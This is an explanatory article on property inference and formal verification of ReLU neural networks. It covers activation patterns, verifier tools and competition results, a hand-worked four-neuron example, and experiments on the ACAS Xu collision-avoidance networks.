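# Property inference for deep neural networks

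## What it means to infer a property of a trained network

Property inference is a family of methods for finding out, after training, under what conditions a neural network gives a certain kind of output. A person names the output, for instance "the predicted class is 5", and a program looks for a condition on the input, or on the neurons inside the network, that guarantees it. The name comes from Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. Their starting point was a gap in how people build networks. Engineers of safety-critical software usually write requirements first and check the program against them, whereas a network learns from examples, often without any written requirements. Gopinath and colleagues proposed to extract such statements from the trained network itself, much as older tools extract them from ordinary programs. ("Property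 inference attacks", in which an attacker extracts facts about a model's training data, are something else.)

### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A neural network computes a function. It takes a list of numbers, say the 784 pixel values of a small image of a handwritten digit, and returns another list, often one score per class. The class with the highest score is usually the prediction. In a feed-forward network the computation runs in one direction through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs $v_1, \ldots, v_p$ of the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In most of the work on property inference that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

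$$\text{ReLU}(w_1 v_1 + \ldots + w_p v_p + b), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The output layer is a plain weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and after training they stay fixed.

A neuron is *on* for a given input if its output is above zero and *off* if its output is zero. When the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear in its input (strictly, linear plus a constant). An on neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged and an off neuron outputs zero, so the first layer is linear in the input. Each later layer takes weighted sums of linear functions, so it is linear too.

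Each neuron's state also puts one condition on the input. If a first-layer neuron is on, the input $x$ satisfies $w \cdot x + b > 0$; if it is off, $w \cdot x + b \le 0$. Either way, the input lies on one side of a flat boundary. Deeper neurons give conditions of the same form, because their sums are also linear in the input once the earlier states are fixed. Gopinath and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the inputs meeting all the conditions form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network computes a single linear function on that region.

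A network with a single input and two hidden neurons is enough to see it:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

For $x \le 0$ both neurons are off and $f(x) = 0$. Between 0 and ½ only the first is on and $f(x) = x$. Above ½ both are on and $f(x) = 1 - x$. No input produces the fourth combination, first off and second on, because $x$ would have to be both at most 0 and above ½. Larger networks are also piecewise linear, but in more dimensions. A network with $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ pieces, though many of the combinations are also impossible.

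### Precondition implies postcondition

An inferred property has the form "precondition implies postcondition". Write $F$ for the network and $P$ for the postcondition, the condition on the output that the user chose. The program looks for a precondition, $\text{Pre}$, such that

$$\forall x:\ \text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(F(x)).$$

The precondition may restrict the input directly, by giving a range for each input number, or it may restrict hidden neurons. A precondition on hidden neurons is usually an activation pattern, which specifies whether certain neurons are on or off and leaves the rest free.

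True but worthless rules of this form are easy to produce. For example, "the input is exactly this image" implies whatever the network outputs for that image, and "the score for 5 is the highest" implies that the predicted class is 5. So a reader has to ask three questions about any inferred property.

Gopinath and colleagues measure how many inputs a pattern covers by its *support*, the total probability of the inputs that satisfy it. In practice, researchers mostly count the examples in a dataset that satisfy the pattern. The support can be tiny. If a pattern fixes every neuron to its state on one image, perhaps only that image and a few near-copies satisfy it.

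A rule that holds for all 60,000 training images of digits is only a *likely* property, because it can still fail on an image outside the set. It becomes a *proved* property when someone shows that it holds for every input in the region, which contains far more inputs than anyone could test. Where a proof is out of reach, Gopinath and colleagues allow a weaker requirement, that the postcondition hold with at least some threshold probability among inputs that meet the precondition. This is enough for some purposes, such as speeding up a classifier, but it gives much less assurance against an attacker, who can search for the exceptions.

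A property can be proven and cover nearly every input of a class, yet still be uninformative. For example, a precondition on neurons very close to the output may tell a reader little beyond the prediction itself. Gopinath and colleagues warn about this when they discuss which layer to pick. There is no general test for usefulness, because it depends on how the property will be used. An engineer who wants to understand an aircraft controller needs ranges of distances and speeds, while a program that monitors the controller in flight can work with neuron states that mean nothing to a person.

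### What a verifier does

The tool for the second question is a verifier. It takes a network, a precondition and a postcondition, and searches for an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition. If it finds one, the rule is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it shows that no such input exists, the rule is proved. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

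The search is easy inside one linear region. The network is linear there, linear inequalities describe the region, and "some other class scores at least as high as 5" is one more linear inequality for each rival class. Linear programming, a standard technique for such systems, can quickly check whether any input satisfies them. The full search is hard because a network can have so many regions. The standard test case in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of its networks has only 300 neurons, but that allows $2^{300}$ combinations of states, about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

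Verifiers are therefore designed to avoid checking the regions one at a time. Marabou, which many property-inference experiments use, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming. It keeps a candidate value for every variable and repairs one violation at a time, either a value out of its bounds or a neuron whose output does not match its ReLU (Geng, Le et al., 2022, *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*). The strongest recent tools instead start by computing the range of values each neuron can take while the input stays within the precondition. If a neuron's range before the ReLU lies entirely above or below zero, the neuron cannot switch, so the verifier has only one case to consider. Sometimes the resulting range for the output is tight enough to finish the proof. If it is not, the tool splits the problem in two, either on a neuron whose range spans zero or by cutting the input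 region, and computes tighter ranges for each half.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

In the worst case, every known complete method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a correct "yes" has evidence a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem with quickly checkable "yes" answers can be translated into this one.

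The first half follows from the linear regions. Someone who claims that a counterexample exists can specify the on/off state of every neuron, and a linear program can then check whether the corresponding region contains a counterexample.

The second half only requires translating one problem already known to be this hard. The usual choice is 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for true/false variables that make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The annual verification competition includes a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that performs this translation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the resulting network, which has one hidden layer of $c + 2v$ neurons and two outputs for $v$ variables and $c$ clauses.

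A network of exactly that size can be built as follows. Let each input run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The clause above gets one neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$. On inputs of 0 and 1, this equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise. Let the first output $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so that on such inputs $y_1 \ge 1$ only if every clause is true. However, setting every variable to ½ also makes every clause neuron zero, whatever the formula. The tent function from earlier can rule out such inputs, because on the interval from 0 to 1 it is zero only at the two ends. It uses two neurons per variable. Let $y_2$ be the sum of the tents and require $y_2 \le 0$. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ then exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

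This describes the worst case and does not predict how long any particular proof will take. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of Manino's instances, which have up to 100 variables each.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. A year later, Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This slightly overstates what the field can do, because 1,080 of the instances concern networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without those, the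 share is 91%.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks, from the report by Ladner and colleagues.

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 36, all counterexamples |
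| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Proof times from the 2010s are a poor guide to what is feasible now. The original ACAS Xu proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

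The parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. The largest network in the table was easy to verify, though on few instances, while the transformers, about two thousand times smaller, were difficult. This is partly because transformers contain harder nonlinearities than the ReLU. The number of neurons that can switch on or off across inputs satisfying the precondition also matters a great deal. The Relusplitter benchmark increases this number without changing the function a network computes, and the same property becomes harder to prove.

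None of the benchmarks in the table involves a language model. Those 1,080 small instances come from the competition's language benchmark, where a language model turns each sentence into a vector. The proof covers only the small classifier that takes this vector as input.

A property reported as "proved" may still be false, because verifiers are programs with bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample, but the competition does not yet require a checkable certificate for a proof, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal. In 2026 the judges penalised α,β-CROWN once and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 94 times for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, far more than the winner did. The makers of that benchmark had removed most images with known attacks, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed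 there, and ACT drew ten penalties elsewhere. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so the verifier and the network can disagree very close to a boundary.

### Small balls around single images

Most of the verification literature on image classifiers asks about one kind of precondition, a small neighbourhood of a single image. Take an image $x$ that the network assigns to class $i$ and a small number $\epsilon$. The ball $B(x, \epsilon)$ contains every image in which no pixel differs from $x$ by more than $\epsilon$. The network is *locally robust* at $x$ if class $i$ keeps the highest score throughout:

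$$\forall x' \in B(x,\epsilon),\ \forall j \ne i:\quad F(x')_i - F(x')_j > 0.$$

The radius is typically tiny. For the vision transformers it was 1/255, a single brightness step in an ordinary digital image. A proof means that no change of that size to that image can alter the label. This is useful because such changes, called adversarial perturbations, fool many networks.

However, it leaves almost all other images uncovered. Geng and colleagues illustrate this on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They take a training image of a 1 and find an altered version, at distance 0.2, that the network labels 8, so any provable ball around the training image must have a radius below 0.2. This is also the closest training image to a certain test image of a 1, but the two are much more than 0.2 apart, so even proving balls around every training image would not cover that test image.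 In their experiments, neighbourhoods of training images covered 0% of the test images.

A larger region is easy to specify when the network has only a few inputs and each has a meaning. ACAS Xu has five inputs, including distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can specify the range in which it should advise "clear of conflict". But nobody can write down the region of a 784-dimensional pixel space that contains the handwritten fives. Geng and colleagues remark that this would be no easier than programming a digit recogniser by hand. Property inference instead gets its regions from the trained network.

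## A four-neuron network worked by hand

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* contains two algorithms for finding preconditions. One takes a single input, records which neurons are on and off, and drops conditions as long as a verifier can still prove the rule. The other runs the network on many inputs and fits a decision tree to the neuron states. A reader can follow both by hand on the paper's running example, a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. An earlier version of the paper, *Finding Invariants in Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Taly and colleagues, 2019), used a simpler network, which comes up below because of a small error in it.

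### The network and its six sectors

The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two output scores:

$$v_{11} = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad v_{12} = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

$$v_{21} = \text{ReLU}(0.5\,v_{11} - 0.2\,v_{12}), \qquad v_{22} = \text{ReLU}(-0.5\,v_{11} + 0.1\,v_{12}),$$

$$y_1 = v_{21} - v_{22}, \qquad y_2 = -y_1.$$

N11 is the neuron with output $v_{11}$, and so on. The postcondition is that the network predicts class 1, which means $y_1 > y_2$. Since $y_2 = -y_1$, this is equivalent to $y_1 > 0$.

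For the input (1, −1), the first layer gives $v_{11} = 2$ and $v_{12} = 0$. The second layer gives $v_{21} = 1$ and $v_{22} = 0$, so the scores are 1 and −1 and the network predicts class 1. For (4, 3), the first layer gives 1 and 7. The sums in the second layer are 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.9 and −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, so N21 is off and N22 outputs 0.2. The scores are −0.2 and 0.2, and the network predicts class 2.

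None of these neurons has a bias, so doubling the input doubles every value in the network and no neuron switches on or off. The regions of such a network are therefore cones, as *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) points out. With two inputs, a cone is a sector around the origin, and its size is an angle out of 360 degrees. The table lists every combination of states that occurs, with directions measured anticlockwise from the positive $x_1$ axis.

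| N11 | N12 | N21 | N22 | Sector | Width | $y_1$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | on | off | −135° to −45° | 90° | $0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | class 1 |
| on | on | on | off | −45° to 23° | 68.2° | $0.3x_1 - 0.7x_2$ | class 1 |
| on | on | off | off | 23° to 34° | 10.5° | 0 | tie |
| on | on | off | on | 34° to 45° | 11.3° | $0.4x_1 - 0.6x_2$ | class 2 |
| off | on | off | on | 45° to 135° | 90° | $-0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$ | class 2 |
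| off | off | off | off | 135° to 225° | 90° | 0 | tie |

Class 1 has the higher score in the first two sectors, which span about 158 degrees in all. Both scores are exactly zero across another 100 degrees. Exact ties are usually rare in a real classifier, but in this example they determine which rules are true.

Only six of the 16 conceivable combinations occur. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) argue that for networks with random weights, the average number of combinations that occur over the whole input space is at most about $n^d / d!$, where $n$ is the number of neurons and $d$ the number of inputs. In their experiments on digit classifiers, the count in two-dimensional slices changed little during training. The formula gives 8 for this network. For an ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons and five inputs, it gives about $2 \times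 10^{10}$, compared with $2 \times 10^{90}$ conceivable combinations. The bound doesn't help for a small network that takes images as input, because with fewer neurons than inputs it is $2^n$, the number of conceivable combinations.

### Closed patterns and why their regions are convex

An input $x$ satisfies an activation pattern $\sigma$ if it puts every neuron that the pattern fixes in the prescribed state:

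$$\sigma(x) \;:=\; \bigwedge_{N \in \text{on}(\sigma)} N(x) > 0 \;\wedge \bigwedge_{N \in \text{off}(\sigma)} N(x) = 0.$$

Four neurons allow 81 patterns, from the empty one, which every input satisfies, to the 16 that fix all four neurons. The activation signature of (1, −1) is {N11 on, N12 off, N21 on, N22 off}, the first row of the table.

A pattern is *closed* if, whenever it fixes a neuron, it also fixes every neuron that feeds into it, directly or through other layers. In a fully connected network, a closed pattern fixes all the neurons in the first few layers (possibly none) plus any selection from the next layer. So {N11 on} is closed, while {N21 on} is not, because N11 and N12 feed into N21.

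Gopinath and colleagues prove that the inputs satisfying a closed pattern form a convex region, defined by one linear inequality for each fixed neuron. The proof uses the same induction as for a pattern that fixes every neuron. A closed pattern fixes every neuron that feeds into a fixed one, so on the inputs that satisfy the pattern, the sum entering a fixed neuron is a linear function $W \cdot x + b$. The inequality is $W \cdot x + b > 0$ if the pattern fixes the neuron as on, and $W \cdot x + b \le 0$ if it fixes the neuron as off. Each inequality defines a half-space, and the intersection of half-spaces is convex.

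For {N11 on, N12 on, N21 on}, the three inequalities are $x_1 - x_2 > 0$, $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $0.3x_1 - 0.7x_2 > 0$. They describe the second sector in the table.

The induction needs closure because a free neuron in an earlier layer may switch within the region, and the boundary bends where that neuron switches. For example, the region of {N21 off}, which is the 202 degrees outside class 1, is not convex because it contains (3, 2) and (−3, −3) but not their midpoint, (0, −0.5). Closure guarantees convexity but is not necessary for it, since the region of {N21 on} is convex even though the pattern is not closed.

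The theorem is older than property inference, and Hanin and Rolnick note that it holds for any piecewise linear activation function. They also warn against a common confusion between regions where no neuron switches, which are always convex, and regions where the network computes a single linear function, which may not be. Without N21, $y_1$ in the example would be zero wherever N22 is off. That area is connected and spans 259 degrees, so it is far from convex, and several combinations of states share it.

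### Input properties and layer properties

An *input property* is a closed pattern that implies the postcondition, so it describes a convex region of inputs. A *layer property* is a pattern on the neurons of a single hidden layer that implies the postcondition. A pattern on the first layer can be both. For example, under {N11 on, N12 off}, $v_{11} > 0$ and $v_{12} = 0$, so $v_{21} = 0.5\,v_{11}$ is positive, $v_{22}$ is zero, and the network predicts class 1.

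A layer property at a later layer is a union of input properties. Gopinath and colleagues show this by extending the layer pattern with every possible combination of states for the neurons that feed into it. Each extended pattern is closed, and together they cover exactly the same inputs as the original. Their layer property for the example is {N21 on, N22 off}. It can be extended with states of N11 and N12 in four ways, but no input satisfies the two in which N11 is off. The other two are the class-1 sectors in the table, so this one layer property covers all 158 degrees.

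This grouping is the main advantage of layer properties. An input property often has very small support. A layer property lets the lower layers vary, so it can group inputs that reach the same internal state through different lower-layer activations. However, its region may have no compact description in terms of the inputs.

### Minimal is not the same as largest

A sufficient pattern may contain unnecessary conditions. It is *minimal* if no coarser pattern implies the postcondition. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) stress in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that minimality depends on whether any conditions can be removed, not on how many remain, and that a network may have several minimal patterns for one class.

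Trying to drop each condition once is enough to test for minimality. Dropping a condition never removes inputs from the region, so a counterexample to one pattern is also a counterexample to every coarser pattern. If a search cannot drop a condition early on, it therefore cannot drop it later, after removing others.

The pattern {N21 on, N22 off} is not minimal. If N21 is on, then $0.5\,v_{11} > 0.2\,v_{12}$, so the sum entering N22 is below $-0.1\,v_{12}$ and N22 must be off. {N21 on} alone is therefore sufficient for class 1. It is also necessary, because if N21 is off, $y_1$ equals $-v_{22}$, which is never positive.

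Going through the table shows that only two minimal patterns for class 1 have any inputs at all:

| Minimal pattern | Neurons | Width | Share of the 158° of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {N21 on} | 1 | 158° | 100% |
| {N11 on, N12 off} | 2 | 90° | 57% |

Neither {N21 on} nor {N11 on, N12 off} is coarser than the other, so a search for "a minimal pattern" may return either. {N21 on} covers far more inputs, but it is hardly an explanation. In this network it restates that $y_1$ is positive, which is the problem with patterns close to the output. {N11 on, N12 off} at least translates into a readable condition on the inputs, $x_2 < x_1 \le -x_2$.

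### Iterative relaxation from a single input

The first algorithm starts from an input that satisfies the postcondition and looks for a closed pattern that is minimal among closed patterns. Trying every closed pattern would take exponentially many verifier calls, so Gopinath and colleagues use a greedy search:

1. Compute the activation signature of the input and ask the verifier whether it implies the postcondition. If it does not, stop and return the signature together with the postcondition itself. The network is linear in that region, so for a convex postcondition the result is still a convex set of inputs.
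2. Free all the neurons of the last hidden layer and ask again. If the rule still holds, free the layer before it too, and continue until the rule fails. The layer whose removal breaks the rule is the *critical layer*.
3. Restore the critical layer and try to free its neurons one at a time, keeping each one free if the rule survives.

A closed pattern cannot fix N21 and leave N11 free, so the search has to remove conditions starting from the last layer.

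From (1, −1) the algorithm makes five verifier calls.

| Call | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N11 on, N12 off, N21 on, N22 off | proved |
| 2 | N11 on, N12 off | proved |
| 3 | no conditions | false, for example at (4, 3) |
| 4 | N12 off | false at (−1, 0) |
| 5 | N11 on | false at (4, 3) |

The third call makes layer 1 the critical layer. Both of its conditions turn out to be necessary, so the algorithm returns {N11 on, N12 off}. (In the pseudocode that Gopinath and colleagues print, the loop runs only while the layer number is above 1. Read literally, it would end before the third call and return nothing. Their own worked example does test layer 1, so the condition should include it.)

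The two counterexamples violate the property for different reasons. At (4, 3), N11 is on, but its output is small compared with N12's, so class 2 scores higher. At (−1, 0), both first-layer neurons are off, so the scores tie at zero.

The resulting property is true and minimal, but it misses the other 68 degrees of class 1, which the algorithm can find only by starting from an input there. From (2, 0), where both first-layer neurons are on and $y_1 = 0.6$, the first call again proves the signature. Freeing the second layer leaves {N11 on, N12 on}, but (4, 3) is a counterexample, so this time layer 2 is critical. Freeing N21 fails because of a tie at (2, 1), but freeing N22 succeeds. After four calls the algorithm returns {N11 on, N12 on, N21 on}, which covers exactly the missing sector.

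So two runs produce two convex pieces that together make up class 1. No single run can return the whole class, because {N21 on} is not closed. Without the closure requirement, a search can try to free the neurons of the signature one by one. The order N11, N12, N21, N22 gives {N21 on}, again after five calls, while the reverse order gives {N11 on, N12 off}. Later searches for minimal patterns also work neuron by neuron.

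### What to do with a tie

The rule "N12 off" is false only because the inequality $y_1 > y_2$ is strict. When $v_{12} = 0$, the second layer gives $v_{21} = 0.5\,v_{11}$ and $v_{22} = 0$, so $y_1$ is never negative. If ties counted as class 1, the rule would be true and would cover 180 degrees.

In the simpler network of *Finding Invariants*, the first-layer neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$. On the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, both neurons are off and both scores are zero. This contradicts the paper's statement that one neuron is on exactly when the other is off. The paper also lists "N12 off" as a minimal pattern for $y_1 > y_2$, but on this line the pattern holds and the postcondition fails.

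Software defaults can also determine how a tie is treated. Most numerical libraries return the first class when scores tie, so a program would label (−1, 0) as class 1. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a query that searches for an input where a rival class scores strictly higher. A tie does not satisfy that query, so on this network the tool would confirm "N12 off". Both conventions are reasonable, but a proof under one may not hold under the other.

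### Learning a rule from data

The second algorithm needs no verifier until it has a candidate rule. Someone picks a layer, runs the network on a dataset, and records for each input the states of that layer's neurons and whether the postcondition holds. A decision-tree learner then looks for a short series of questions about the neurons that separates the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs. Each path from the root to a "yes" leaf is a list of neuron states, which is an activation pattern.

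Five inputs are enough to see how this works on layer 1.

| Input | N11 | N12 | $y_1$ | Class 1 wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1 | yes |
| (2, −3) | on | off | 2.5 | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | −0.2 | no |
| (−1, 2) | off | on | −0.1 | no |
| (−1, 0) | off | off | 0 | no |

A standard way to choose the first question uses entropy, which measures how mixed a group of examples is. If $p$ is the share of "yes" examples, the entropy is $H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is 0 when all the examples have the same answer and 1 when they are evenly split. The learner picks the question that lowers the average entropy most.

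With two "yes" and three "no" examples, the initial entropy is 0.971. Splitting on N11 gives one group with two "yes" and one "no", and another with two "no". The average entropy, weighted by group size, is then $\tfrac{3}{5} \times 0.918 = 0.551$, an information gain of 0.420. Splitting on N12 gives the same gain, so the learner can start with either neuron. It then splits on the other, and the only "yes" leaf is {N11 on, N12 off}. Iterative relaxation found the same pattern, and a single verifier call proves it.

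Now remove (4, 3) from the data. Two "yes" and two "no" examples remain, and N11 separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1 against 0.311 for N12. The learner stops after one question with the rule "if N11 is on, class 1 wins". The rule fits all four examples and is false. A verifier would refute it with (4, 3) or another input from the same part of the plane. (If (−1, 0) is missing instead, the learner comes up with "N12 off", which fails at the tie.)

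This small example shows the difference between a likely property and a proved one. The rule fails in 12% of the directions in which N11 is on, but a test of 20 of those directions chosen at random would still miss every exception about 8 times in 100. In a larger network, the exceptions can occupy a much smaller share of the region, so even a large dataset may contain none.

The result depends on the choice of layer as well as the data. On layer 2, N21 is on for both "yes" cases among the original five inputs and off for all three "no" cases. One question is therefore enough to separate them, and the learner returns {N21 on}, the exact rule for class 1. No rule on layer 1 could capture class 1 exactly, because (2, 0) and (4, 3) produce the same on/off pattern in that layer but belong to different classes.

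On real data, a leaf may contain a few examples that break the postcondition. Gopinath and colleagues discard these impure leaves, rank the other rules by support, and pass them to the verifier. For a classifier, they train the tree to predict the class instead of yes or no, so one tree yields candidate rules for every class.

### Strengthening a rule after a counterexample

A refuted rule may be close to a true one, so Gopinath and colleagues try up to twice to repair it by fixing the states of more neurons. First they find the neurons in the layer that have the same state on every data point satisfying the rule, and add those states to the pattern. If the verifier refutes this version too, they fix every neuron in the layer to its state on one of those data points. If that also fails, they discard the rule.

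Only two data points, (1, −1) and (2, −3), satisfy the false rule "N11 on" from the four examples, and N12 is off for both. The first attempt therefore gives {N11 on, N12 off}, which the second verifier call proves. This narrows the rule from 180 to 90 degrees. The original rule was wrong on only 22 of the 90 degrees removed, and the other 68 belong to class 1.

The counterexample only triggers the repair. The new conditions come from the data that fitted the rule, so the repair can fail. Suppose the dataset also contains (2, 0), which belongs to class 1 and has N12 on. The learner still produces "N11 on", but N12 is now on for some supporting points and off for others, so the first attempt adds nothing. The result of the second attempt depends on which point it uses. If it uses (1, −1), it finds the true rule. If it uses (2, 0), it tries {N11 on, N12 on}, which (4, 3) refutes, and the algorithm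 discards the rule.

The 2025 tool by Gopinath and colleagues narrows the region differently. It finds the smallest and largest value of each input and each neuron in the layer among the supporting data points, and runs the verifier only on that box. For "N11 on" and its two supporting points, the box is $1 \le x_1 \le 2$ and $-3 \le x_2 \le -1$. The network predicts class 1 everywhere in this box, so the first query succeeds even though the rule is false in general. If a query fails, the tool fixes the neuron values to those of one supporting point. If that also fails, it fixes the input as well. The statement then covers a single input and cannot fail. A reader of such a proof has to check how large the remaining region is.

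### How many verifier calls each method needs

To find one property around one starting input, iterative relaxation calls the verifier once for the signature, at most once per hidden layer, and at most once per neuron in the critical layer. That is at most 21 calls for a digit classifier with ten hidden layers of ten neurons, and 57 for an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50. The calls get harder as the search goes on, because the first covers a single linear region and each neuron the algorithm frees adds combinations for the verifier to rule out.

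Decision-tree learning needs one call per rule, or three if it needs both rescue attempts. With a separate query for each rival class, as in the 2025 tool, a classifier for the ten digits needs nine queries per attempt. Fitting the tree takes little more computation than running the network on the dataset. However, a rule on a late layer leaves all the earlier neurons free, so the full query can be hard to solve from the start.

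Gopinath and colleagues used a shortcut for this in their digit experiments. They cut off the layers below the pattern and treated the neurons of the chosen layer as the inputs of a smaller network. A proof for the smaller network carries over to the full one, but a counterexample may not, because it may use neuron values that no real input produces. In the hand-worked example, the shortcut would reject {N21 on} because the output layer alone does not exclude $v_{21} = 1$ and $v_{22} = 2$, which would make class 2 win. It would accept {N21 on, N22 off}, so the shortcut needs the condition on N22 even though that condition is redundant for the whole network.

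## The 2019 experiments on a collision-avoidance network and on digit classifiers

Gopinath and colleagues presented property inference at a software-engineering conference in San Diego in November 2019. They had tried it on a drone controller whose five inputs all have a physical meaning, and on classifiers that take the 784 pixels of a digit image as input. The code is public under the name *Property Inference from Deep Neural Networks*. The group issued an erratum in 2020, but the corrected text still contains some table entries that are impossible or very unlikely.

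### The ACAS Xu system

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a new family of such systems, ACAS X, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of the drone it protects (the *ownship*) and a nearby aircraft (the *intruder*) to issue one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

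Early versions of ACAS Xu looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement, an array of 45 small networks that takes less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use, and the system's other five measurements are the inputs of that network.

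| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| range | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| $\theta$ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| $v_{own}$ | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| $v_{int}$ | speed of the intruder | feet per second |

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five output scores. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, so the postcondition "clear of conflict" means that this advisory has the lowest score.

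Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex and used it to check ten hand-written properties of these networks. At least one property was not a good requirement. It was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, and the team then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

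These networks are research prototypes. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) notes that their training data came from an early version of the ACAS Xu table. It introduced open-source imitations because parts of the real system were not public. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still used such imitations.

### One large pattern and 3,600 small ones

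Gopinath and colleagues chose one of the 45 networks and ran it on 384,221 inputs with known labels. They fitted a decision tree to the neuron states of each layer, which took about 45 seconds per layer. The trees for the first five layers yielded roughly 45,000 patterns, most of which cover very few inputs. At layer 5, for example, the 776 patterns for "weak left" cover 3,742 inputs, an average of fewer than five each. The patterns that cover many inputs are all for "clear of conflict".

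| Layer | Patterns for "clear of conflict" | Total support | Largest support of one pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 220,395 | 32,384 |
| 2 | 1,924 | 219,149 | 51,709 |
| 3 | 3,923 | 249,771 | 26,134 |
| 4 | 1,554 | 208,136 | 25,489 |
| 5 | 834 | 2,237,734 (as printed) | 109,147 |

The total for layer 5 is impossible because it is nearly six times the size of the dataset. The leaves of a decision tree do not overlap, so patterns from one tree cannot cover more inputs than the dataset contains. The most likely explanation is an extra digit, since a total of around 224,000 would be in line with the other layers.

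The largest pattern at layer 5 matters most for the rest of the study. Its support is 109,417 in the text and 109,147 in the table, probably because two digits were swapped. Either way, this single pattern covers 28% of the data. Deeper layers do not always give larger patterns, though. The largest patterns at layers 3 and 4 cover fewer inputs than the largest at layers 1 and 2.

Reluplex did not prove this pattern as the tree produced it. Gopinath and colleagues had to apply both of their repair steps, and the proof then took less than five minutes. The second step copies the states of a single supporting input and can exclude many of the others. The 109,000 inputs therefore support the candidate rule, and the proved rule may cover far fewer.

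"Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks" also divides the layer pattern into input properties by adding the neuron states of the earlier layers. Doing this for 5,532 of the 109,417 supporting inputs gave 3,600 distinct patterns, and Reluplex proved all of them, taking about a minute each on average. These proofs are quick because fixing the first four layers makes the network linear up to layer 5, so only the free neurons in the last two layers can still switch on or off.

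Covering 5% of the pattern's support took about 60 hours of verifier time. Each input property covers only about 1.5 data points on average, although it also covers every other input in its convex region.

All of these proofs rely on Reluplex, which calculates with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result.

### Turning a pattern into ranges

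An input property is hard to read in its original form. With four layers fixed, it consists of more than 200 inequalities, each of which can involve all five inputs. An engineer would rather have a separate range for each input, so Gopinath and colleagues compute an *under-approximation box*, a set of ranges $lo_i \le x_i \le hi_i$ that lies entirely inside the region of the pattern. If the pattern implies an advisory, the network gives that advisory for every input in the box.

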